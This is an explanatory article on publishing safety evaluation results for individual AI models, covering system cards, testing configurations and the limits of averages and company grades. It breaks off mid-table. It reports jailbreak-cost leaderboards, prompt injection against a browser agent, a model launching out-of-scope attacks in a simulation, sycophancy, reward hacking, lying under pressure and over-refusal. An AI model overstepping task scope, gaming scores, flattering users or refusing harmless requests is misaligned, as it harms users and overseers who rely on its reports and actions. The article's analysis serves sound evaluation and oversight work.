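# Publishing AI Safety Evaluation Results for Each Model

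## What does it mean to publish safety results for each model?

Companies that build large AI models run safety evaluations, usually before release and sometimes after, to measure what harmful things a model can do, will do, or can be made to do. Each company then decides how much of the results to publish. Some publish a long document about each new model, usually called a system card, and others publish a sentence or nothing. Per-model disclosure means publishing specific safety results for one named model, rather than one grade or average for a whole company or a group of models.

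### One test from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its new chatbot helps people who ask for something harmful. Its testers write 200 requests, including ones for a phishing email aimed at pensioners, tips on hiding an eating disorder, and the recipe for a nerve agent. They send each request to the model once. Graders then check every answer against a written rule for what counts as help. The model complied with 6 of the 200 requests, so the developer enters 3% in its table.

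A reader can do very little with that number alone. The six answers behind the 3% could be rude limericks or usable nerve-agent recipes, so the reader needs to know what they were. The reader also needs to know whether the testers asked plainly, as in ordinary use, or disguised their requests as a determined attacker would, because a low rate is much harder to achieve against disguised requests. The testers made each request only once, and a request that fails the first time may succeed on the fifth. It also matters who decided whether a partial answer with a warning counts as help, since the judge may have been another AI model. A model that refused everything would score 0% but be useless to a nurse with a question about overdoses, so the refusal rate on harmless questions should appear next to the 3%. The published results should also include the model's exact version and settings, and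 the margin of error for a sample of 200.

Real tests look much like this one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model in 2023, describes how the company wrote prompts meant to draw out hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice, then had software classifiers and people judge the answers. OpenAI's product page, *GPT-4* (2023), gave casual readers much less detail. It described the model as "82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content" than GPT-3.5, on internal evaluations. An 82% reduction could be a fall from 50% to 9% or from 5% to 0.9%, and a buyer would feel quite differently about those two products.

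Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and, in *EvalCards*, proposed a short record that should accompany any score. It lists the benchmark (the fixed set of test questions), the metric, how testers prompted the model, and the name of any outside evaluator. When they filled in the record for OLMo 2 7B Instruct, an openly released model, they could enter nine capability results but only one safety score, 80.6, with no metric, so readers can't tell from the record what the score measures. For Qwen3-4B-Base, they entered eleven capability results and no safety results. This may be partly because it is a base model, which developers train further to make chatbots.

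### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

The 200-request test measures behaviour, which is what a model does when somebody asks it for something. Tests for bias, made-up facts and deceiving the user also measure behaviour. A high score can be good or bad depending on what the tester counts, since 3% compliance and 97% refusal are the same result.

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what harmful tasks a model can do without restrictions, so a high score is bad news. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to bring out the model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation. The same institute found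 that giving models better tools consistently raised their hacking results, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. A developer that puts little effort into elicitation can therefore get a low score for a dangerous model.

Tests of safeguards measure how well a model's protections (its refusal training, filters and monitoring) resist deliberate attempts to get past them. Testers attack the safeguards and record how often they succeed or how long it takes. The worst thing they can find is a universal jailbreak, a reusable attack that makes the model answer most harmful requests in a field. High resistance is good news, but again only if the testers were skilled.

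Capability and safeguard results belong together because most developers' own safety policies link them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. OpenAI, for example, committed in the policy METR quoted not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability level until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe this as an if-then rule: if a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of control has to reach a matching one. Readers need both measures to tell whether the developer kept the rule.

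The kinds of result are also easy to confuse. The Microsoft policy that METR quotes rates a model "low" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it does not respond to questions about such attacks or responds only with information already public. But not responding is a behaviour, so a model that contains dangerous information and refuses to share it could get the same rating as one that lacks it, even though a jailbreak could extract the information from the first.

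### Degrees of disclosure

A developer with a test result can publish none, some, or nearly all of it. These are the options for the 200-request test.

| Degree | What the public gets | Per-model disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | No |
| A claim of testing | "We tested the model thoroughly before release" | No |
| Pass or fail | "The model met our standard for refusing harmful requests" | Only if the developer names the model, the test and the pass mark |
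| A score | "The model complied with 3% of harmful requests" | Yes, for a named model |
| A score with its method | The 3%, with the topics, number of attempts, grading rule and model version | Yes, for a named model |
| Evidence others can rerun | All of the above, with the requests, the answers, the grading instructions and access to the same model | Yes, for a named model |

Saying that a model was tested doesn't count as publishing a safety result, because the claim would be true whatever the testers found. "We tested the model thoroughly" is consistent with a compliance rate of 3% or 60%. Reporting that the model passed counts only if the reader knows what would have been a failure. Otherwise, it is no more informative than a claim of testing. OpenAI's 82% is a score published without its method, so it barely counts.

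For many tests, the bottom row is probably the ideal. But a developer that publishes its 200 requests also makes them available to anyone training the next model, and a model that has seen them in training can do well on the test without being any safer. In a biological weapons test, the questions and correct answers may themselves be dangerous.

One document can also report some results in more detail than others, so a reader who knows only that a model has a system card doesn't know how much its developer disclosed. The GPT-4 system card reports that the launch version scored 19 percentage points better than the latest GPT-3.5 at avoiding one type of made-up fact and 29 points better at avoiding another. It also reports that an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, concluded that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources unaided. For harmful content, the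 card includes sample answers, which OpenAI acknowledged it had hand-picked as illustrations.

### Where the practice came from

In August 2018, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM proposed in *FactSheets* that suppliers of AI services publish declarations covering purpose, performance, safety and security, similar to those that makers of telecommunications equipment already issue. Each declaration would cover a whole service rather than a single model, because one service may contain many models and safe components can combine into an unsafe system. The declarations would be voluntary at first, and suppliers would do their own testing. Arnold and colleagues recognised that suppliers who choose their own metrics and test conditions may choose flattering ones, so they proposed standardising the tests precisely enough for customers to repeat them.

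Two months later, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), a group mostly at Google, proposed that every released model come with its own one- or two-page record of its version, intended uses, test data, results and caveats. They presented the paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, at a conference in January 2019. They were worried about face-recognition software that worked well on average but badly for darker-skinned women, a fault that researchers had found only after the products were in use. They therefore wanted results broken down by group and by combinations of groups. Their two example cards were for a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector, and a template made for such models has no obvious place for a test of whether a model can help with nerve agents. Dhar and colleagues similarly complain that model cards lack a dedicated structure for safety evaluations.

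The term "system card" first referred to an explanation of a whole product, because a card for one model cannot explain a product built from many. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) presented a prototype for the ranking of posts on Instagram. OpenAI cited both model cards and system cards as inspiration for its 2023 GPT-4 system card. A reader in the LessWrong thread *GPT-4* put the card's length at 60 pages. More than 50 outside experts had helped to probe the model. OpenAI compared an early version that had few safeguards with the version it launched, and often described the early one to show the risks with the fewest safeguards in place.

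Governments then asked companies for promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to publish a report for every significant new public release, including the safety evaluations they had run "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". The document's opening summary omits that limit and describes the companies' duty as testing and making the results public. The promise also covered only models more powerful overall than anything then on the market. Read literally, it allowed a company to release a model slightly weaker than a rival's best without publishing a report on it.

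Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, recount that when eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the point of comparison to each company's own most advanced model. They looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that the signatories (sixteen by then, with Apple) had kept their promises. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, seven of them about public reporting, including one about safety evaluations. The average score was 52%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Nobody had set up a way to monitor the promises, and Wang and colleagues concede that a company may have done things it never wrote about. That could explain missing evidence for most of the promises, but a company that promised to report publicly and didn't has broken that promise.

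At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the UK and South Korean governments obtained further promises from sixteen companies, including firms from China and the Middle East. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, commits the companies to publish safety frameworks and to report their models' capabilities, limitations and proper uses. Its reporting clause does not mention safety evaluations by name, whereas the 2023 text did. The companies also promised to be publicly transparent about how they carried out their frameworks, except where this would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They were to share fuller detail with "trusted actors", such as their home governments. California and the European Union have since passed laws that cover some of the same subjects as the 2023 and 2024 promises.

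### Who would use a result, and the dispute over publishing it

Mitchell and colleagues listed the readers they hoped for, from engineers to the people affected by a model's decisions. The list is a little different for today's general-purpose models. A parent choosing a homework helper could compare how two products handle self-harm requests, although few parents will open a 60-page document, and most users would probably hear of a bad result from a journalist. A bank that puts a model behind its customer chat has more reason to read closely. Stelling and colleagues point out that firms building on a model may inherit its operational and legal risks, and the bank will care much more about behaviour and safeguards than about virology. Researchers can repeat a test, or show that it never measured what its name suggests. A regulator can compare a dangerous-capability result with the company's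 own policy and check whether the matching safeguards were in place on the day of release. Rival developers learn that a 3% failure rate is achievable, which makes 10% harder to excuse. They also learn where a competitor is strong, and attackers can read the same results.

Whether developers should publish such results for every model is in dispute. Supporters argue that people who use a model, or are affected by it, have no other way to judge it. They say that developers who can choose what to reveal will tend to reveal what flatters them, and that if a report goes only to a government, the public has to trust both the developer and the government. Those who prefer confidential reporting answer that a detailed public account of what a model can do, and of which protections failed, helps people who want to misuse it. They add that publication gives away commercial secrets, and that a company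 required to publish every bad result has a reason not to look for them. An official evaluator with full access may also learn more in private than the public would from a document edited for release. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, treats the question as one of sorting information by recipient, an approach both sides could accept. They would agree that the 3% figure is safe to publish and that the nerve-agent recipe is not, but they disagree about the requests, the method of attack and the name of the safeguard that failed.

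## What counts as one model?

Publishing safety results for each model requires deciding what counts as one model, and product names are a poor guide. Two customers using Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, can get different answers to the same harmful request because one uses Anthropic's chat site and the other has connected their own software to the model. A test result therefore applies only to the configuration tested, which includes the exact version of the model and its safeguards, instructions, tools and settings.

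### What varies under one name

Developers often release several sizes of a model under one name. Llama 3.1, Meta's 2024 family of downloadable models, came in three sizes. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta published only one vague sentence about its weapons tests, which named only the largest model. Readers can reasonably assume that the two smaller models contain no more knowledge about weapons than the largest, but not that they refuse harmful requests as reliably.

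A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, also change over time. Developers save copies during training and may keep updating the model after release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and its sister product Mythos 5.1 attributes all the evaluations to the final version in its summary of the weapons and autonomy findings, but its detailed pages attribute several of the weapons scores to an earlier copy without the usual refusals. Anthropic had a good reason to use that copy, since a model that refuses to answer looks less capable than it is, but someone who read only the summary would think those scores came from the final version.

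Users can often choose how much computing a model spends on a problem, a setting called reasoning effort. *Technical Specifications of Claude Fable 5.1*, a listing by the reseller CometAPI, gives five levels, from low to max. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the computing limit in its tests changes how capable a model appears. The highest setting doesn't always produce the best result. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 two days after publishing it, because the model had done best on one test at high effort rather than max.

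The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, can matter more than the choice of model. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 harmful requests in seven languages and counted how often its response did not help with the harm. On the chat site, where Anthropic's system prompt includes safety instructions, the rate was 99.53%. Through the API, the interface for other companies' software, it was 94.67% with no system prompt, so the model failed about eleven times as often. The ranking of models also changed. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Fable 5.1 through the API, at 96.34%, but lower on the chat site, at 98.54%. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but included practical detail. A company that writes its own system prompt can't rely on either set of figures.

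Safeguards can even differ between two users of the same product. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, so that the company can make it refuse a wider range of requests from users who seem high-risk.

### One set of weights, two products

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. It offers Mythos, with looser safeguards, to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic also tested whether its models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5.

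Anthropic gives no such figure for Fable 5.1. When Fable's filters flag a hacking request, most versions of the product pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer. The filters fired consistently in all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so the company concluded that Fable is about as good at hacking as Opus 4.8 and referred readers to that model's card. This is a reasonable shortcut, but it depends entirely on the filters. For anybody who gets past them, the Mythos result is the relevant one. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent about 74 hours trying to get past them and got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, though in four sessions its testers got one with help from a second, weaker model.

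The two products also perform differently on ordinary work. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line coding, were 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1.

A product can behave slightly worse when it falls back to another model. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June 2026, it inferred from an audit of Mythos 5 that Fable 5 would misbehave about as rarely, because the underlying model was the same. For the 5.1 pair, Anthropic audited the whole product, including its filters and fallback, and found minor regressions on several measures because the fallback models are less well behaved than Fable itself. The earlier inference was probably close, but Anthropic could only find the difference by testing the whole product.

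Even within one document, the same name can refer to more than one configuration. In the hacking tests, "Mythos 5.1" means the model without safeguards, but in part of the behaviour audit it means the model with every filter except the cyber ones. Readers can still use the results because Anthropic describes the configuration each time.

### Results before and after safeguards

Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI argue that companies should test each model both before and after they apply safeguards. The result without safeguards matters if someone steals the model or gets around its protections. A model may also seem safe only because it isn't very capable, and then nobody learns that its safeguards are weak until the company puts them on a stronger model. Conversely, when a model reliably refuses harmful requests, tests can miss a dangerous ability.

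Bowen and colleagues demonstrated this with four models, all now long superseded. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When the questions were rewritten as realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with 50% of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. The demonstration was rough because the researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used questions mild enough not to trigger refusals.

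The accompanying position paper, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, identifies three gaps in what companies disclosed:

- Companies rarely tested models both with and without safeguards. Google reported only "after" results for Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic only "before" results for Claude 3.5.
- They had no standard methods, so readers could not compare results.
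- They often reported results too vaguely to inform policy.

Bowen and colleagues recommend requiring companies to give both sets of results to approved government bodies. Public reports could include less, but they should at least state whether a model passed a danger threshold that the company set in advance. Someone who prefers confidential reporting could accept most of these recommendations.

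AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra shows how easily readers can mistake a "before" result for an "after" one. The institute tested a pre-release version in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that screen for hacking) switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. The article explains that the test was a simulation and that the classifiers were off, but its headline omits both facts.

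AISI noted that OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, but Help Net Security gives no figure for how often they succeed, which a company deciding whether to use Astra needs to know. Astra may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. It often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. The rate might have been much lower if a supervisor had answered "no". The comparison with the older models is more informative than the 29.2% itself, and it is a good reason to publish the result, because filters sometimes fail.

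The same confusion arose in December 2026. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, again tested with safeguards off, broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Both statements can be true because they concern different configurations.

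"Before safeguards" is ambiguous. OpenAI combines refusals that the model learns in training, separate classifiers, and later checks for misuse. Switching off the classifiers leaves the trained refusals in place, so a tester has to say which safeguards were off.

| Result | What the testers ran | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 245 working exploits in 250 attempts | Mythos 5.1, safeguards off | What could an attacker do if the filters failed? |
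| No working exploit from the model alone in about 74 hours | Fable 5.1, filters on, under attack | How hard is it to get past the filters? |
| 94.67% harmless responses | Fable 5.1 through the API, no system prompt | How does the model handle harmful requests without instructions? |
| 99.53% harmless responses | Fable 5.1 with the chat site's system prompt | How does it handle them on the chat site? |
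| Out-of-scope attacks in 29.2% of runs | Pre-release GPT-6 Astra, cyber classifiers off | How often does it overstep in this simulation when no filter stops it? |

### Agents built on a model

An agent is a product in which a model carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or an email account. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents from public information available at the end of 2025. Only four had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30, and the researchers found no public information about outside testing for 23. Some developers may have run tests and kept the results private. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but received substantive comments on only four agents.

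Most of these agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a seller might point to the card for the underlying model. But that card gives a buyer little information about how the model behaves once it has a memory, tools and permission to act. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, gives users little opportunity to intervene while it works, and security researchers found that attackers could give it commands through malicious text on a web page. A test that only sends harmful questions to a chatbot would miss this vulnerability. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet itself.

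It is less clear who should do the testing. HubSpot, for example, sells a tool that businesses use to build their own agents on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and its customers can't inspect the model. HubSpot could at least test the default setup, the one configuration it fully controls, and publish the results.

### Updates, exemptions and altered copies

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the model became sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The name had stayed the same, so anyone who looked up GPT-4o's system card would have read about an earlier version. OpenAI later said that its standard tests and a trial with users had looked good. Some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but none of its pre-launch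 tests measured sycophancy. If a rule had required OpenAI to publish new results with the update, the company would probably have published reassuring ones, but outsiders would at least have known there was a new version to test.

Earlier that month, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get a separate one because it was not a frontier model. This is a fair argument for dangerous capabilities, because a model weaker than one already tested is unlikely to reveal a new danger. Anthropic similarly reserves the right to skip its most laborious tests for models that don't advance the frontier. But a weaker model can be worse at responding to a suicidal user. Fable 5.1 is more capable than Fable 5, yet it did worse on harmful requests through the API, so developers can't infer that a model behaves well from how capable it is.

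Open-weight models raise a further difficulty because anyone can download and alter them. Filters on the developer's servers don't apply to downloaded copies, and a user can train the refusals away. Some developers try to solve this by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. When AISI examined this method in open-weight protein models, it found that the filtering was effective but might not withstand further training. An "after safeguards" result for an open-weight model therefore describes only the original copy. The developer can't test every altered copy, but it can remove the safeguards from its own model and publish what that version can do. Anyone who releases an altered copy as a product should test that copy.

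### When a change needs new results

A workable rule would require new results only where a change could make the published ones wrong. New weights would require fresh tests of behaviour and safeguards, and of dangerous capabilities if quick checks showed a gain in ability. Better tools or a higher effort setting would also require capability tests. After a change to a filter, a fallback model or a system prompt, the developer would repeat the behaviour and safeguard tests and keep the old capability results. It could carry over any other result if it named the original configuration and explained why the result still applied, as Anthropic did for Fable's hacking ability. Every change to the weights would get a new dated version, which a registry would need anyway. California's SB 53 covers much of this only with the phrase "substantially modified".

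If even a trivial change makes something a new model, developers will spend their time documenting trivial changes, and readers will struggle to find the important ones. Useful fixes will also arrive late. Within two days of releasing Fable 5, Anthropic revised one of its safeguards to trigger a fallback to an Opus model. A full round of tests would have delayed that change considerably. For Mythos 5.1, the outside evaluator METR had ten business days of access for a preliminary assessment of just one risk.

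If the bar for counting as a new model is too high, small updates can add up to a large change. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If none had counted as a new model, the published results would have described a version that nobody could still use. Developers would also have a reason to call a new model an update. The bar should probably be low for automated tests, which are easy to repeat, and higher for expert trials that take weeks. Even then, the tests would miss a fault that nobody had thought to measure, as happened with GPT-4o.

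## What do averages and company grades hide?

A company that sells five models and runs twenty tests on each has a hundred results, and few readers want all of them. Averages and grades shorten the list. How much a reader loses depends on what has gone into the figure:

- A company grade covers several models from one developer.
- A composite score combines one model's results on several tests.
- A trend combines results over time, often from a changing set of models.
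- A pooled report covers several developers and withholds their names.

### One company with four models

Suppose a company sells four models and runs the same safety test on each.

| Model | Failure rate | Share of use |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 1% | 60% |
| Fast | 2% | 25% |
| Coding | 2% | 10% |
| Legacy | 35% | 5% |

The company could summarise the table in at least three ways. Here r₁ to rₙ are the failure rates, and w₁ to wₙ are the shares of use, which add up to 1.

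| Summary | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mean | (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) ÷ n | (1 + 2 + 2 + 35) ÷ 4 = 10% |
| Usage-weighted mean | w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ | 0.60 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 1.75 = 3.05% |
| Maximum | the largest of r₁ to rₙ | 35% |

The simple mean, 10%, is the least useful of these figures because it isn't the failure rate of any model or the share of all customers' conversations that go wrong.

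If the test resembles ordinary use, the weighted mean predicts how many conversations will go wrong. In 100 million conversations, about 3 million would fail. Legacy would cause 1.75 million of those failures with only 5% of the use. The company could more than halve the total by cutting Legacy's failure rate to 2%, but readers can't learn either fact from the 3.05% average alone.

An attacker can choose Legacy and succeed 35% of the time. The weighted mean understates this danger because it is calculated as if attackers were spread across the models like ordinary customers. If half of all attackers chose Legacy and the rest were distributed like customers, the overall success rate would be about 19%. The weights for deliberate misuse therefore depend on the models' failure rates, and they change as attackers learn which model is weak.

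The maximum also has faults. One badly run test can determine it, and it doesn't change when a company improves its other three models. It can also exaggerate the danger. If Legacy is too old to provide useful information about weapons, its tendency to discuss them matters much less, so the maximum should cover only models capable of the harm in question.

Models from the same company can differ widely in safety. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than Anthropic's own models. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI sold at the same time, cooperated with simulated requests to plan terrorist attacks and design bioweapons, with little resistance. Anthropic acknowledged that its test setup may have put OpenAI's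 models at a disadvantage. Even so, a single grade for OpenAI would have hidden the difference between o3 and the other two models.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of safety results for named models. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. In its announcement, Gray Swan (2026) grouped five models from Anthropic and OpenAI at the safe end, with rates "between 0.7% and 9.5%". The highest rate is more than thirteen times the lowest, but the announcement doesn't give each model's rate. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives some individual figures, including 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

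### One attacker with four companies to choose from

An attacker can choose among different companies' models. In July 2026 FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that compares the safeguards of leading models from different developers. FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 designed with expert guidance against each of four models, in five areas of risk, including chemical weapons and hacking. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. It then estimated what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak.

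| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The mean is about 174 jailbreaks per model, which is not close to the count for any of the four. It makes Grok and Gemini look safer than they were in the test, and it makes the other two look vulnerable even though they withstood the jailbreak attempts.

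Averaging the costs would be worse. Even if $14,000 were the exact price for the two strongest models, the mean would be about $7,100, while an attacker needs only $58 to break Grok. The worst case is the lowest cost. A single figure for one model can also hide differences between areas. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that an attack on Grok that worked in every area tested cost $58, while one that worked only for hacking cost $24.

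FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will try another, so everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest frontier models available. This seems broadly right, though FAR.AI concedes that some attackers will give up, or will attract attention while trying other models. Its test measured only whether the safeguards failed, not whether the answers would have helped anyone build a weapon.

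An attacker needs only one working jailbreak, so the difference between 249 and none matters far more than the difference between 448 and 249. A count of zero doesn't prove that a model is secure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

FAR.AI tested one flagship model per company, so its table can't show whether an older or cheaper Claude or GPT model would also have scored zero. Each of the two zeros is a result for a single model and can't be treated as an average for Anthropic or OpenAI.

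Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a minimum standard, a set of known attacks that any frontier model should withstand. According to the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), failing the standard shows that people can easily jailbreak a model, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that the model is secure. Each model has to pass on its own, so a strong result for one can't make up for a weak result for another.

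### What goes into a company grade

The best-known company grades come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies that summer. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts divided the domains among themselves and gave every company a letter grade in each of their domains, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so a C could mean that the experts agreed the company was mediocre or that they disagreed sharply. The letters are also less exact than they look, since OpenAI's score of 2.28 is a C in the index's table and a C+ in its text.

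Only four of the 37 indicators are a model's results on safety benchmarks. The others include protection for whistleblowers, military contracts, and whether the company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. A customer who took the grade as a rating of the product could easily go wrong:

- Z.ai received a D-, but its GLM 5.1 scored higher than any other tested model on HELM AIR, a Stanford benchmark of whether models refuse requests that laws and company policies forbid.
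- Meta received a D+, although the index has no benchmark results at all for its flagship, Muse Spark.
- xAI's single F draws on three versions of its model. The evidence on dangerous capabilities concerns Grok 4.1, the evidence on watermarking and privacy concerns Grok 4.2, and the benchmark scores belong to Grok 4.3.

xAI's F is still defensible. The reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of minors, and a company's record of real harm should count for more than a benchmark.

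Company grades also cover things that testing a model can't show, such as whether an employee can safely report a problem or whether anyone has the authority to stop a release. The institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. That finding is useful to a regulator, an investor or someone deciding where to work. But Anthropic's C+ doesn't help a business choose between two Claude models, because it applies equally to both. Company-wide risk reports have the same limitation.

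### Several tests in one score

Unlike a company grade, a composite score describes a single model, but the model's rank can depend on which tests are included. The Future of Life Institute's evidence includes HELM Safety, which averages five tests of harmful answers, jailbreak resistance, social bias and needless refusal. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Max came first of the eight models with HELM Safety results. The same model came fifth of eight on a composite from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit.

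The averages can also contain mistakes that only the separate results reveal. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 tie on HELM Safety at 0.87, where 1 is best. But Gemini scored 0.87, 0.93, 0.00, 0.94 and 0.75 on the five tests, and the mean of those scores is 0.70. The published 0.87 is the mean of the four nonzero scores, so the zero appears to have been dropped, possibly for a good reason. It is the score for accuracy on a multiple-choice test of social bias, where even guessing should earn some points, so Gemini may have given its answers in a form that the grading software couldn't read.

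In the same document, Gemini's average HELM AIR score is 0.77, but its scores in the four categories run from 0.81 to 0.85. No average of those four numbers can be lower than all of them, so at least one of the five figures must be wrong or come from a different calculation.

GLM 5.1 scored highest on HELM AIR, at 0.94, but lowest of the eight models on XSTest, at 0.46. XSTest checks that a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. GLM 5.1 most likely refuses too many harmless requests, though this isn't certain because it also scored lowest on a simple test of refusing harmful ones. Whatever the cause, the HELM AIR score alone would mislead a hospital or school that wanted direct answers to sensitive questions.

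The Center for AI Safety's composite is called the Risk Index. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* explains that it averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. These are four of the results that the Future of Life Institute collected in May 2026:

| Test (lower is better) | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
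|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in to attacks on agents | 44.5 | 41.5 | 90.1 | 68.0 |
| Answering hazardous virology questions | 42.3 | 84.0 | 43.9 | 99.5 |
| Misjudging its own accuracy on exam questions | 28.1 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 50.3 |
| Lying under pressure | 17.1 | 9.9 | 48.3 | 53.8 |
| Deception in text-based games | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| Harmful acts in adventure games | 20.8 | 24.4 | 3.9 | 18.8 |
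| Average | 34.8 | 42.3 | 47.1 | 57.7 |

Grok 4.3 has a better average than Gemini 3.1 Pro and did better on five of the six tests. But it did much worse on the sixth, which covers attacks on agents, and a company that wants an assistant to read its email should care most about that test.

The virology test also has a surprisingly large influence, accounting for most of the gap within two pairs of models. Without it, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 would almost tie, at 33.3 and 33.9, and so would Grok and Gemini, at 47.7 and 49.3. That influence may be appropriate, since helping with a dangerous virus is worse than misbehaving in an adventure game. But then equal weights are hard to defend, because under them overconfidence on exam questions counts as much as answering questions about hazardous viruses.

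Missing results can also make averages misleading. Qwen3.6 Max has no result for attacks on agents, so its average of 56.3 covers only five of the six tests. If it had done as badly as Grok on the sixth, its average would have been about 62, and it would have ranked seventh instead of fifth.

There are still good arguments for the Risk Index. One organisation runs every test on every model, so the results are easier to compare than figures from the developers' own documents. The Center for AI Safety also chose tests on which more capable models don't automatically do better, so that developers can't pass off a gain in ability as a gain in safety. When the center launched the index in late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led its capability rankings and came ninth for risk. The separate scores are public, so readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

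Some results should probably never be combined into one number. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a leaderboard for national-security risks, pairs each harmful request with a similar harmless one and reports separate scores for harmful answers and needless refusals. It ranks models by the score for harmful answers but shows the refusal score beside it, so readers can see if a model ranks well by refusing everything.

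### When the average improves and the models get worse

Averages over time are also hard to compare, because the set of models changes and so does how much people use each one. If a company has two models and both get worse, its average score, weighted by use, can still improve if enough people switch to the safer model.

| | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Share of use before | Share of use after |
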